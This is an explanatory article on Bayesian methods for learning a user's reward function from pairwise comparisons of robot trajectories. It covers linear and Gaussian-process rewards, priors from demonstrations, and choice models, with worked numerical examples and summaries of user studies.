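# Bayesian methods for refining robot policies from human preferences

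## What the method does and the ideas it needs

Bayesian methods for refining robot policies from human preferences adjust how a robot does a task it can already do. A person watches two versions of the robot's behaviour and says which they prefer. A program keeps a probability distribution over what that person might want, updates it after each answer, and changes the robot's behaviour accordingly.

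A robot arm carries a mug of coffee from a counter to a desk without dropping the mug or spilling the coffee. One user thinks it moves too fast and passes too close to an open laptop. Another is happy with the same motion and would find anything slower annoying. The arm works properly but lacks information about the person using it. In *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) simulate nearly this scene, with a seven-jointed arm that carries a coffee cup past a laptop and a person.

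### Policies, trajectories, features and rewards

A policy is the rule a robot uses to choose an action in each situation. A trajectory is the record of every state and action in one run of the policy, for example from lifting a mug to setting it down. The user sees only trajectories. Many policies include some randomness, so the same policy can produce different trajectories from the same start.

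A trajectory contains far more detail than people have preferences about, such as the angle of every joint at every instant. Most of the methods therefore work with features, which are numbers that each summarise one aspect of a trajectory. In Merker and colleagues' coffee scene, four features are relevant to the task: the horizontal distance to the laptop, the height above the table, the horizontal distance to the person, and how upright the cup stays. The table also holds an apple, a bowl, a fork and a marker pen, which should be irrelevant.

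A reward function gives each trajectory a score, higher for behaviour the user likes better. The simplest common form is linear. It multiplies each feature by a number, the reward weight, and adds up the results:

R(trajectory) = w₁ × feature₁ + w₂ × feature₂ + …

Suppose the arm can take a direct route or a detour, and each route has two features, quickness and clearance from the laptop, that range from 0 to 1. A careful user gives quickness a weight of 0.3 and clearance a weight of 0.7, while a hurried user gives them 0.8 and 0.2.

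| Route | Quickness | Clearance | Score for the careful user | Score for the hurried user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.41 | 0.76 |
| Detour | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.71 | 0.56 |

The two users disagree about which route is better because they weight the same feature values differently. The program can compute those values from the arm's motion, but it has to learn each user's weights.

### Why the user compares behaviours

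Writing the weights by hand is difficult because people have a hard time specifying everything a robot should optimise, as Bıyık, Kochenderfer and Sadigh (2020) observe in *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning*. *Learning Dynamic Robot-to-Human Object Handover from Human Feedback* (2016) gives an example where this easily goes wrong. People usually hand things over very fast, but they slow down for elderly people and young children. A reward that favours speed would look right in most trials but be wrong for those recipients.

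The user could instead show the robot what to do, either by steering the arm remotely or by pushing it through the motion. *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy*, a doctoral thesis (Bıyık, 2022), notes that an arm with many joints is hard to operate and that good demonstrations may take expertise. Even a skilled demonstration can mislead, because people's habits do not always match what they want from a machine. The thesis cites work by Basu and colleagues suggesting that people prefer an autonomous car to drive more timidly than they do. Users also have limited attention, so someone guiding the mug by hand may keep it well clear of the laptop without thinking about how close it comes to a person. Merker and colleagues set out to correct this kind of lapse.

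In *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues (2017) point out that people struggle to put a number on how much reward an action or a trajectory deserves. It is easier to watch two trajectories and pick one. Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli (2012), in *A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries*, built their method on the fact that an expert who cannot produce a behaviour may still recognise it, or tell which of two attempts comes closer. The expert and the machine need no shared language, since the expert only has to see a difference between two physical performances.

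However, each comparison reveals very little. Its answer has two possible values, so it carries at most one bit, the information in the result of a fair coin toss, and less if the answer was predictable. A demonstration, by contrast, supplies an action for every time step. Zhou and Biyik (2026), in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, note that asking a person thousands of comparison questions is often impractical. Bıyık's overview *Training Robots with Natural and Lightweight Human Feedback* raises the same concern that comparisons spare people the work of demonstrating but can require so many rounds that an ordinary user would give up. Many of the methods in this field are therefore designed to get more information from each answer.

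### The loop

The prior is the distribution over reward functions before the user has answered anything. The likelihood is the probability of the user's answer if a given reward function were theirs. The posterior, which roboticists also call the robot's belief, is the distribution after the answers so far. By Bayes' rule, the posterior is proportional to the likelihood times the prior.

In a simplified version of the mug example, the user is either careful or hurried, and each has a prior probability of 0.5. People sometimes slip or find two options hard to tell apart, so we assume that a careful user would choose the detour 82% of the time and a hurried user 27% of the time. If the user chooses the detour, multiplying prior by likelihood gives 0.41 for careful and 0.135 for hurried. Dividing each by their sum gives posterior probabilities of about 0.75 and 0.25. A second choice of the detour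 would raise the probability of a careful user to 0.90. The first answer lowered the uncertainty from 1 bit to about 0.81 bits, a reduction of about 0.19 bits, well below the one-bit maximum.

Real systems consider a continuous range of weights instead of two, but they go round the same loop:

1. Start from a belief about the reward weights.
2. Choose two trajectories and show them to the user.
3. Record which one the user prefers.
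4. Update the belief with Bayes' rule.
5. Change the robot's behaviour to suit the new belief, then ask again or stop.

Each posterior serves as the prior for the next question, so the program doesn't have to reprocess old answers. This assumes, as Bıyık states, that each answer depends only on the current question and the person's reward weights. The assumption fails if the user gets tired or changes their mind after seeing what the arm can do.

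The order of the steps can also vary. Some systems collect all the person's answers before changing the behaviour once, and some start from a belief informed by earlier demonstrations. In the thesis, Bıyık recommends using demonstrations first where they exist, because they give broad but imprecise information that comparisons can then refine.

### One best reward model or a distribution over many

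Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard way of fitting language models to human judgement, starts from the same kind of comparison. Engineers usually train a neural network, the reward model, to predict which of two outputs people will prefer. Training looks for the single setting of the network's parameters that makes the recorded answers most probable. Reinforcement learning, which improves a policy by trial and error, then adjusts the policy to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly.

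Cercola, Capretti and Formentin (2025), in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference*, object that this training yields only a point estimate, a single best guess with no measure of its uncertainty. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) similarly argues that a deterministic network cannot represent uncertainty, because it maps each output to one fixed internal description and assigns all the probability to it.

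In the mug example, suppose the program believes there is a 55% chance that the user is hurried and a 45% chance that the user is careful. A program that keeps only the more probable user will send the arm along the direct route, just as it would at 99%. A program that keeps the whole belief can average the scores in the table, which gives 0.60 for the direct route and 0.63 for the detour. The detour scores higher even though the user is probably in a hurry, because it is decent for either user while the direct route is poor for the careful one. Averaging is only one way to act on a belief. A more cautious designer might give the worst case more weight, which also requires keeping both possibilities. Brown and Niekum (2019) argue more generally in *Deep Bayesian Reward Learning from Preferences* that point estimates of the reward rule out a rigorous analysis of uncertainty, and therefore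 of whether the resulting policy is safe.

A distribution also helps in choosing the next question. In Merker and colleagues' example, a user demonstrates how to carry the mug but pays little attention to its distance from a person. The program checks the demonstrations for signs of this and adjusts its belief about the weights. The belief stays narrow for the laptop weight, which the demonstrations covered well, and close to zero for the apple weight. For the weight on distance to the person, it becomes flat, meaning that all values are equally likely. A useful next question therefore compares two trajectories that differ in how near they come to the person. A pair that differed only in distance to the apple would waste the user's time. With a single vector of weights, the program could not distinguish a well-supported weight from one that arose by chance.

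These advantages matter most when the user has given few answers. As consistent answers accumulate, the distribution narrows, and acting on all of it becomes nearly the same as acting on the best guess. The distribution's accuracy also depends on the assumptions behind it. If the features leave out something the user cares about, such as motor noise, Bayes' rule can still produce a narrow posterior around the wrong weights.

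### What "Bayesian-inspired" covers

Bayes' rule is much harder to apply to a neural network with millions of parameters than to two candidate users, so many systems use approximations that take less computation. The most common is an ensemble, in which engineers train several reward models separately and treat their disagreement as a rough measure of uncertainty. If five models all score the detour above the direct route, there is probably no need to ask the user which is better, but if they split three to two, the question is probably worth asking. Another approximation is dropout, in which engineers switch off random parts of one network and measure how much its predictions change.

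Zhou and Biyik say neither is strictly motivated by Bayesian principles. An ordinary ensemble has no explicit prior to multiply by a likelihood. Its members differ because they started from different random settings or were trained on different data, so their predictions can agree and all be wrong. A method that tracks or uses uncertainty about preferences without computing a posterior can fairly be called "Bayesian-inspired".

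Not every approximate method is Bayesian, but a method that specifies a prior and a likelihood and then approximates the posterior is still Bayesian, since almost no realistic posterior has a simple formula. Cercola and colleagues, for example, use the Laplace approximation, which replaces the true posterior with a bell curve centred on the best-fitting parameters. The distinction matters in practice because researchers can test how close such an approximation comes to the true posterior. Being Bayesian does not by itself make a method more accurate, and a good ensemble may serve a user better than a crude approximation.

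### A short history

The 2012 method of Wilson and colleagues already included most of the loop. An expert watched two short runs from the same starting state and chose the one closer to the behaviour they had in mind. The method learned a posterior over policies directly, without first learning a reward function. In 2017, Sadigh and colleagues used a distribution over reward functions instead and had the program construct the comparisons.

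Also in 2017, Christiano and colleagues trained neural networks as reward models from human comparisons. A network can work without hand-picked features, but its many parameters made Bayesian inference require a great deal of computation, and ensembles and dropout became the usual ways to estimate uncertainty. Bayesian research continued alongside this work. Brown and Niekum proposed a Bayesian method for tasks in which the robot works from images, and Bıyık and colleagues used Gaussian processes, which are probability distributions over functions, to model nonlinear rewards without a neural network.

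In 2025 and 2026 several groups brought Bayesian inference back to neural reward models, mostly by applying it to a small part of the problem. Cercola and colleagues apply it only to the last layer of the network, and Zhou and Biyik only to a low-dimensional slice of the parameters. *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) instead trains a network to output an approximate posterior over the probability that one text response beats another. Not all of this work concerns robots. Cercola and colleagues tested their method on a mathematical test function and a small language model, while Zhou and Biyik used simulated control tasks. Linear reward functions, with one weight per feature, have stayed in use for robot arms, and Merker and colleagues used one in October 2026.

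## Choosing what the robot is unsure of, and its starting belief

Before the first comparison, the designer has to choose the form of the reward function and a prior. The form limits which preferences the program can learn, and the prior sets how probable each of them is at the start.

### Linear rewards

A linear reward has the form R = w·φ, where w is the list of reward weights and φ is the list of feature values. Park and Collins (2026) note in *Simultaneous Forward and Inverse Human-in-the-Loop Optimization* that most Bayesian reward models take this form.

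A linear reward sets a fixed rate of exchange between features. The careful user in the mug example has a weight of 0.3 for quickness and 0.7 for clearance from the laptop, so a gain of 0.3 in clearance makes up for a loss of 0.7 in quickness. This rate is the same whether the mug is nearly touching the laptop or far from it. More of a feature is also always better or always worse, so a linear reward on height can't represent a user who wants the mug about 30 cm above the table. A feature can be any calculation on the trajectory, so the designer can fix this by adding one for the distance from the 30 cm mark, but then has to guess the shape of the user's preference before asking about it.

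Merker and colleagues restrict w to the unit ball, the set of all lists of weights whose squares add up to at most 1. *Learning reward functions from diverse sources of human feedback* (Bıyık, Losey and colleagues, 2021) does the same. Doubling every weight doubles every score but leaves the order of the trajectories unchanged, so without a limit, infinitely many lists of weights would give the same ranking. The careful and hurried users' weights have lengths of 0.76 and 0.82, so both fit inside the ball.

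The linear form is attractive mainly because it needs few answers. With four features, the program has only four numbers to learn, and one answer can give information about all of them. In the mug example, the detour has 0.4 less quickness than the direct route and 0.6 more clearance. A user who never made mistakes would choose the detour only if 0.6 × w₂ were greater than 0.4 × w₁, that is, if the clearance weight were more than two-thirds of the quickness weight. That condition rules out exactly half of the possible weights. Real people make mistakes, so the program makes that half less probable instead of discarding it. The same weights score every trajectory, so the answer also changes the program's predictions about routes the user has never seen.

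### What comparisons leave open

A comparison depends only on the difference between two rewards. If we add 5 to every score in the mug example, the careful user's scores rise from 0.41 and 0.71 to 5.41 and 5.71, but the gap is still 0.30, so the user's answers stay the same. A person who dislikes both routes and a person who would be happy with either can therefore give identical answers. The learned reward ranks behaviours, but it can't show whether the best one is good enough.

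Anything the two trajectories have in common also cancels out. If both routes keep the mug equally upright, the answer gives no information about the weight on uprightness. The program can learn a feature's weight only from pairs of trajectories that differ in that feature.

Features also need to measure what people care about. Merker and colleagues had a robot arm carry a knife past a stove, and their stove feature was the distance to the centre of the cooktop. The gripper could pass close to the stove's edge while staying well away from the centre, so a trajectory could score well on the feature and still look too close. Designers can also learn features from recorded behaviour instead of writing them by hand. *Improving through Interaction* (2026) lists several ways to do this, including principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which the recordings vary most. Learned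 features can save design work, but they may be hard to name, which is a problem if the robot needs to tell the user what it is unsure about.

### Gaussian processes

Bıyık and colleagues used a variant of mini-golf to show the limits of a linear reward in their 2020 paper. A Fetch robot hit a ball towards eight targets, and each user privately gave the targets different scores from 2 to 9. The reward's two features were the speed and angle of the shot, which were all the robot could vary. A linear reward can favour fast or slow shots and left or right ones, but its maximum always lies at the edge of the robot's range, so it can't favour a target in the middle. The distance to each target would have made better features, but the program didn't have the targets' locations.

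A Gaussian process avoids this problem by describing the rewards of trajectories directly, without a weight for each feature. For any set of trajectories, it gives a joint bell curve over their rewards. The curve has an average for each trajectory, usually zero at the start, and a covariance for each pair, which says how closely their rewards are expected to move together. A formula called the kernel computes the covariance from the features. The kernel in Bıyık and colleagues' paper starts from

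k(a, b) = exp(−θ × ‖a − b‖²)

where a and b are the feature lists of two trajectories, ‖a − b‖² is the squared distance between them, and θ sets how quickly the similarity fades.

In the mug example, the squared distance between the direct route and the detour is 0.4² + 0.6² = 0.52. With θ set to 10, the kernel value is about 0.006, so the two rewards are almost independent. A third route with a quickness of 0.85 and a clearance of 0.25 is much closer to the direct route, with a kernel value of 0.95. An answer that raises the expected reward of the direct route will therefore raise the third route's by nearly as much and barely affect the detour's. With θ set to 1, the kernel value for the direct route and the detour would be 0.59, so answers about one would influence the other. A larger θ can capture detail that a small θ might blur, but it needs more answers because each one affects a narrower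 range of routes.

Since comparisons only determine differences in reward, Bıyık and colleagues choose an arbitrary reference point and fix its reward at zero. They do this by subtracting a second term from the kernel, which removes all uncertainty about the reward at that point. This doesn't exclude any preferences, because adding a constant to a reward function doesn't change its ranking.

The resulting reward can have a peak in the middle of the range, or several peaks, without any extra features. This flexibility requires more answers and more computing time. An answer mainly gives information about similar trajectories, and the number of dissimilar ones grows quickly with the number of features. If each feature had five distinguishable levels, two features would give 25 combinations and ten would give almost ten million. The computation also grows with the number of answers. Each comparison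 adds two trajectories, so after 200 comparisons the program works with a 400 by 400 table of covariances. The exact posterior is also no longer a Gaussian process, so the program has to approximate it.

### How the two forms compare in experiments

Bıyık and colleagues first compared the forms on two simulated tasks. In one, a car responded to another car cutting in front of it, and the features were the distance to that car, speed, heading, and distance to the nearest lane centre. In the other, a robot hit a falling capsule towards baskets, and the features were how far the capsule travelled and how many times it flipped. The simulated users' rewards were either linear in these features or included their squares and products. Each method chose up to 200 comparisons, and the researchers repeated every experiment five times.

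The Gaussian process predicted users' answers better than the linear model when their rewards were nonlinear. The linear model's accuracy varied widely in that case because it depended on how well a linear function fit each user. When the rewards were linear, the linear model learned faster, but the Gaussian process eventually matched it. The Gaussian process also learned faster from comparisons chosen to be informative than from random ones.

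Most randomly generated trajectories were uninteresting. The car often just moved back and forth a little. The researchers therefore kept only test trajectories that differed enough from one another. They caution that a test set full of uninteresting trajectories could have made random comparisons look as good as chosen ones.

Bıyık, Huynh and colleagues (2023), in *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning and Optimization*, added a swimming robot with ten features, all averages of its angles, velocities and motor torques. For users with linear rewards, the Gaussian process did worse than the linear model on this robot and was still improving after 200 comparisons. The researchers attribute this to the larger number of features. They suggest a program could keep a belief about whether the user's reward is linear and choose its comparisons accordingly, but they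 didn't test this.

Computing time was also a problem, because choosing one comparison for the Gaussian process took about 80 seconds, even with only 1,000 precomputed trajectories to choose from. The 2023 paper therefore tests a shortcut for cases where the user only needs the best trajectory, not a reward that is accurate everywhere. One of the two trajectories in each comparison is always the current best guess, so the program only has to search for the other, which took 0.12 seconds. In 50 simulated runs on each task, the shortcut found better trajectories early in the driving and swimming tasks. In the driving task, the slower method eventually did better, probably because the shortcut can neglect regions whose reward it underestimates. The simulated users' rewards were drawn from the same Gaussian process that the program used as its prior, which made them unusually easy to model.

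The mini-golf study tested both forms with ten people, who each answered 50 comparisons. Fifteen were used to fit a Gaussian process that chose its own comparisons, 15 to fit a linear model that did the same, and 15 to fit a Gaussian process with random comparisons. The last five were used as a test. Afterwards the robot played the best shot according to each method, and the person rated each shot from 1 to 9.

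| Method | Test answers predicted correctly | Average rating of the final shot |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian process, chosen comparisons | 74% | 6.9 |
| Gaussian process, random comparisons | 62% | 5.1 |
| Linear reward, chosen comparisons | 62% | 3.4 |

The Gaussian process with chosen comparisons was significantly better than both alternatives on both measures. The two alternatives tied on accuracy but received quite different ratings. This suggests that a linear reward can predict many answers correctly and still lead the robot to choose the wrong shot, since the shot it scores highest is always at the edge of the range. However, the study was small, with five test comparisons per person, and the researchers picked a task that a linear reward on speed and angle can't represent. The study shows that this limitation can matter to real users, but it didn't measure how often the limitation affects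 everyday tasks.

A linear reward can also approximate a Gaussian process. Park and Collins do this with random Fourier features, which are waves computed from the original features at randomly chosen frequencies. A weighted sum of enough waves can approximate any smooth reward, so the program again only has to learn a list of weights. They want to adjust assistive devices to outcomes that users care about, but so far they have tested the method only on simulated users, whose rewards also came from a Gaussian process. A drawback of the method is that people can't interpret a weight on a wave the way they can interpret a weight on the distance to the laptop.

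### A uniform prior and a prior from demonstrations

The simplest prior for a linear reward is uniform over the unit ball, which makes all allowed weights equally likely. This avoids favouring any particular kind of user, but it also leaves out common-sense knowledge about what users want. Under a uniform prior, a user who wants the coffee close to the laptop is just as likely as one who wants it far away. With four features, only one-sixteenth of the prior has the right sign on every weight. The robot may therefore use the first few answers to learn things that almost anyone could have told the designer.

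A demonstration can supply much of this information at once. Bıyık and colleagues assume that people are more likely to demonstrate trajectories with higher rewards. With this assumption, their 2021 paper on combining demonstrations and comparisons computes the new prior as

prior(w) ∝ exp(β_D × w·Φ) × P(w)

where P(w) is the original prior, Φ is the sum of the features over all the demonstrations, and β_D says how reliable the demonstrations are. In the mug example, suppose the careful and hurried users are equally likely at first and the user demonstrates the detour. The detour scores 0.71 for the careful user and 0.56 for the hurried one. With β_D set to 5, the formula raises the probability of a careful user from 0.50 to 0.68.

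The formula is a simplification. A full calculation would also divide by the sum of exp(β_D × w·φ) over all the trajectories the person could have demonstrated. Without this sum, a feature can gain weight just because its value is high in the demonstration, even if it would be equally high in every alternative.

In simulations, even one demonstration saved many comparisons. The researchers measured how closely the learned weights pointed in the same direction as the true ones. To match a program that had one demonstration and ten comparisons, a program without demonstrations needed 30 comparisons in a driving task, 35 in a spacecraft landing task, and 20 in a reaching task with a Fetch arm.

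Three demonstrations gave better results than one in the landing task and, at first, in the driving task, but worse results with the Fetch arm. Bıyık and colleagues explain that good demonstrations are harder to give with the arm, so the extra ones made the prior more confident about the wrong weights. Three were still better than none, but the researchers found one demonstration the most reliable choice in practice.

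They also argue that demonstrations should come before comparisons. A demonstration contains the same information whenever the person gives it, but a program that already has it can choose better comparisons. In 100 simulated runs on each of four tasks, this order was consistently slightly better than adding the demonstration afterwards. Both orders did much better than using no demonstration, especially in the early comparisons.

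Fifteen people then trained a real Fetch arm to reach a goal while avoiding a block and staying low. They trained it once with five demonstrations, and once with one demonstration and 15 comparisons. They judged that the arm did the task better with the comparisons, and they preferred that system for future use. With demonstrations alone, the program often put too much weight on avoiding the block. When the researchers moved the block closer, the arm sometimes didn't try to reach the goal. But people didn't find the combined system significantly easier to use, and several complained about waiting about 45 seconds for each comparison. Both systems began with demonstrations, so this study tested the value of adding comparisons. The evidence for the prior comes from the simulations.

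### Finding out what the demonstrations missed

The prior from demonstrations treats all features alike, even though a person may have demonstrated some carefully and neglected others. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) introduces a way to detect which features were neglected. For example, the distance from the laptop will be similar in all of a person's demonstrations if they pay attention to it, but will vary if they neglect it.

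Some features normally vary more than others, so the researchers simulate robots that do and don't optimise each feature and record how much that feature varies in both cases. The program then uses Bayes' rule to calculate the probability of every possible set of neglected features and picks the most probable one. The number of possible sets doubles with each added feature, from 16 for four features to 256 for eight, so a language model first removes the features that seem irrelevant to the task.

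The program can't tell from the variation alone whether the user doesn't care about the distance to the laptop, or cares but was busy keeping the cup upright. If the user paid no attention to a feature, every possible weight explains the demonstrations equally well, so the program has to ask. Merker and colleagues tested requests for more demonstrations in a study with 12 people and a real robot arm. The extra demonstrations improved the learned reward by about 2% of the range between the worst and best trajectories when the robot named the feature it was unsure about, but made the reward slightly worse when it didn't.

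### The informed prior

In their follow-up paper, Merker and colleagues keep the diagnosis but ask for comparisons instead of more demonstrations. The program approximates the posterior from the demonstrations with a multidimensional bell curve. It then leaves the curve unchanged for well-taught features, widens it for poorly taught ones and narrows it around zero for irrelevant ones, as in the earlier example of the laptop, the person and the apple.

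The program expresses uncertainty as precision, which is 1 divided by the variance. High precision means a narrow belief, and zero precision means a flat one. To set the precision for an irrelevant feature, the program asks a language model about it ten times, then multiplies the share of "irrelevant" votes by the median precision of the well-taught features. The table applies this to the coffee scene with made-up numbers.

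| Feature | Diagnosis | Weight suggested by demonstrations | Average in the informed prior | Precision in the informed prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance to laptop | Well taught | 0.6, standard deviation 0.1 | 0.6 | 100 |
| Distance to person | Poorly taught | −0.1, standard deviation 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| Distance to apple | Irrelevant, 9 of 10 votes | 0.2, standard deviation 0.2 | 0 | 90 |

The demonstrations in this example suggest that the user slightly prefers the mug to pass close to people. If the program kept that belief, the user would need to give several answers to correct it. With a flat prior, the first answer can move the weight in the right direction.

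The researchers tested the prior on the coffee scene and on a similar one in which an arm carries a utensil past a stove and a person. The simulated user gave ten demonstrations that neglected one or two of the four relevant features, which made ten cases in each scene. To score a method, the researchers took the 20 test trajectories it rated highest and calculated how good they really were for the user. The baseline was the standard method, which combined the same demonstrations with a uniform prior.

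Across all 20 cases, the informed prior was 13.0% better than the standard method after five comparisons and 11.3% better after ten. The largest advantage, 30.8%, came after four comparisons in the stove scene, when the user had neglected both the distance to the person and whether the utensil pointed at them.

Two further tests help explain the gain. When the researchers only set the irrelevant weights close to zero, the results were better than the standard method's but worse than the full informed prior's. Much of the benefit therefore came from discarding misleading information about neglected features. When they used the bell curve unchanged, the results were worse than the standard method's, so the approximation itself didn't cause the improvement.

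The informed prior does harm when the diagnosis is wrong. In some runs the program classed a well-taught feature as poorly taught and discarded good information, so the robot made worse choices until enough comparisons had replaced it. Classing a poorly taught feature as well taught would leave a misleading belief in place. The language model adds another risk because it has to judge what "a typical human" would consider necessary and answer "irrelevant" when in doubt. If a user had an unusual concern, the robot would start with a high probability that they didn't have it.

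### Telling the user what to look at

The program can also use the diagnosis to help the user answer. Before the comparisons, the robot tells the user which features it is uncertain about, such as the distance to the person, and asks the user to focus on them. The program then assumes that the user ignored all other features and updates only the weights of the features the robot named.

In simulation, these explanations had mixed results. When the user had neglected two features, the explanations made little difference to the informed prior. When the user had neglected one, they helped for the first few comparisons, but the results then got worse. This is partly because the weights must stay within the unit ball, so raising one can force another down. If the laptop weight is 0.9, the weight on the person can be at most about 0.44. If further answers push the person weight up to 0.8, the laptop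 weight has to fall to 0.6 or below, even though the user never said that the laptop mattered less. The answers show that the user wants the mug further from people, but not how much clearance from the laptop they would give up for it.

Merker and colleagues then ran a study with 12 participants on the coffee scene, comparing the standard prior with the informed one, each with and without explanations. Every participant tried all four versions. In each version, they answered ten comparisons about a robot that had neglected the laptop and ten about one that had neglected the person.

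Both the informed prior and the explanations significantly improved the learned reward. Each helped by about the same amount on its own, and combining them gave the largest gain. With explanations, people also found the comparisons easier to answer and understood their purpose better, and average workload fell from about 25 to about 17 on a scale from 0 to 100. The informed prior had no effect on workload.

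However, when people ranked the four versions, the differences weren't statistically significant. Their comments suggest a reason. One participant found it easier to teach the robot when they knew what it was unclear about, while another liked balancing the features themselves. A third wasn't sure how much to prioritise the named feature over the others, information that was also missing in the simulations.

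The researchers tested the new method under favourable conditions. The program received the true list of neglected features, so it couldn't make a wrong diagnosis. A simulated user provided the demonstrations, and the researchers told participants the task's four goals and showed them three good examples. Participants therefore judged the robot by the researchers' goals, which may be easier than working out their own preferences. The researchers measured the reward after ten comparisons, so the study can't show whether explanations become harmful later.

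Comparisons were much less physically demanding for these participants than extra demonstrations had been for people in the earlier study, at 3.8 against 31.7 out of 100. Overall workload was also lower, at 17.4 against 24.2, but that difference wasn't significant.

In a final test, they ran the learned behaviour on a real arm carrying a knife through a kitchen with a stove and a cat. When the demonstrations had neglected the cat, the arm carried the knife noticeably closer to it after ten comparisons with the standard method than with the informed prior. When the demonstrations had neglected the direction of the blade, the methods produced similar behaviour. The available trajectories included many different blade angles, so even random comparisons gave the program information about that preference.

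### Which form and which prior to use

A linear reward is a good starting point when the designer can name the relevant features and users are likely to want either more or less of each. It needs few answers, and people can inspect the weights. A Gaussian process is worth the extra answers it needs when there are only a few features and users may prefer a value in the middle of the range. A designer who isn't sure which to use could start by asking users for a few comparisons between low, medium and high values of a feature. Repeated choices of the medium value would be evidence against a linear reward.

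One good demonstration is usually worth using to set the prior, since it can replace ten or more comparisons. A uniform prior makes sense when nobody can demonstrate the task well or when the demonstrations are likely to mislead. The informed prior is most useful when there are several demonstrations of uneven quality and the user will answer only a few comparisons. It still needs to be tested with demonstrations from real people and a diagnosis made by the program itself. It also requires a separate weight for each feature. A Gaussian process has no such weights to keep or flatten, so a designer who chooses one would need another way to use the diagnosis.

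## Modelling a person's answer and updating the belief

Once the program has a prior, it needs a likelihood that allows for wrong answers, especially when the two rewards are close.

### From a difference in reward to a probability

The standard likelihood is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives each option a positive strength and makes the chance of choosing an option equal to its share of the total strength. For trajectories A and B, the strength is the exponential of the reward, R, multiplied by the rationality coefficient, β:

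P(A over B) = exp(β R(A)) / (exp(β R(A)) + exp(β R(B)))

Dividing the top and bottom by exp(β R(A)) leaves only the difference between the two rewards:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β (R(A) − R(B))))

The right-hand side is the logistic function, σ, applied to β times the reward difference. With a linear reward, where R(A) = w·φA, this becomes

P(A over B) = σ(β w·(φA − φB))

The coefficient β sets how reliably the user chooses the trajectory with the higher reward. When β is 0, every probability is 0.5 and the answers contain no information. As β grows, the curve steepens towards a step, and the user almost always chooses the better trajectory, however small its advantage. The mug example used a β of 5. For the careful user, the detour scored 0.30 more than the direct route, so the chance of choosing it was σ(1.5), or 82%. For the hurried user, it scored 0.20 less, so the chance was σ(−1.0),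 or 27%.

Only the product of β and the weights w affects the answers, so doubling the weights has the same effect as doubling β. A program that learns both without limiting either can't distinguish a reliable user with mild preferences from an unreliable one with strong preferences. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) point out in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* that economists and psychologists use the same formula to describe choices in general, calling it the Luce-Shepard choice rule.

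### One update by hand

Suppose the user is one of three people, each with a prior probability of 1/3. The first cares only about speed, the second about both speed and clearance, and the third only about clearance. Route A scores 2 more than route B on speed and 2 less on clearance, so φA − φB = (2, −2). β is 1, and the user chooses B.

| Candidate user | Weights | R(A) − R(B) | Chance of choosing A | Chance of choosing B | Posterior after B |
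|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed only | (1, 0) | 2 | 0.881 | 0.119 | 0.075 |
| Balanced | (0.6, 0.8) | −0.4 | 0.401 | 0.599 | 0.374 |
| Clearance only | (0, 1) | −2 | 0.119 | 0.881 | 0.551 |

To get the posteriors in the last column, the program multiplies each prior by the chance of choosing B, which gives 0.040, 0.200 and 0.294, and then divides each product by their sum, 0.533. This sum is also the probability that the program would have given to answer B before asking.

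The second question compares two new routes, C and D. Route C scores 3 more than route D on speed but 1 less on clearance. The three candidates would choose C with probabilities of 0.953, 0.731 and 0.269. If the user chooses C, multiplying these by the previous posterior and dividing by the sum of the products gives new posterior probabilities of 0.144, 0.555 and 0.301. The balanced user is now the most probable, since neither of the other two would be likely to choose both B and C.

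For any number of answers, Bayes' rule becomes

P(w | all answers) ∝ P(w) × P(answer 1 | w) × P(answer 2 | w) × …

where each likelihood also depends on the question. Multiplying the likelihoods relies on the assumption, mentioned earlier, that each answer depends only on the question and the user's weights. The order of the answers then doesn't matter, and a repeated answer counts as fresh evidence. If the program asked the first question ten times and the user chose B every time, the probability of the clearance-only user would reach 0.98. A real person would probably remember their first answer and repeat it, so the other nine would add very little.

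The value of β also affects what the program learns from the first answer:

| β | Speed only | Balanced | Clearance only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| 1 | 0.075 | 0.374 | 0.551 |
| 5 | 0.00002 | 0.468 | 0.532 |
| Infinite | 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 |

With an infinite β, the answer rules out the speed-only user but can't separate the other two, because both prefer B. With a β of 1, the same answer can separate them, because the balanced user has only a slight preference for B and would often choose A. Some inconsistency therefore helps the program learn how strong a preference is. With an infinite β, one slip also gives the user's true weights a probability of zero, which no later answer can raise. A finite β can still make the belief overconfident if it is too high for the user.

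With a continuous range of weights, the sum over the three candidates becomes an integral, which the program usually has to approximate.

### The probit model, ties and rankings

The probit model starts from a different account of mistakes. The user perceives the reward of each trajectory with a random error that follows a bell curve, and chooses the one that seems better. If the errors have a standard deviation of s, then

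P(A over B) = Φ((R(A) − R(B)) / (√2 × s))

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. The √2 appears because both trajectories contribute an error.

With matching scales, the probit and logistic curves are almost the same for small differences in reward. At a difference of 2, both give the better trajectory a probability of about 0.88. They diverge at larger differences. At a difference of 5, the logistic curve gives a wrong answer a probability of about 0.7% and the probit curve about 0.2%, so one careless answer distorts the belief more under the probit model. The probit model is more convenient when the belief about the reward difference is Gaussian, as it is under a Gaussian process prior, because the average probability of an answer then has an exact formula.

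Neither model has a place for "about equal". Knox and colleagues let people answer "same" or "can't tell", discarded the second kind of answer, and counted the first as half a vote for each trajectory. A more explicit model lets the user say "about equal" whenever the perceived difference falls below a threshold, δ:

P(A) = σ(β (R(A) − R(B)) − δ)

P(B) = σ(β (R(B) − R(A)) − δ)

P(about equal) = 1 − P(A) − P(B)

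In the first question of the worked example, with δ = 1, the speed-only and clearance-only users would each answer "about equal" with probability 0.22, and the balanced user with probability 0.45. This answer would raise the probability that the user is the balanced one from 0.33 to 0.50. Counting it as half a vote for each route would raise that probability only to 0.43. A tie can be informative because it suggests that the user's weights balance the differences between the two trajectories.

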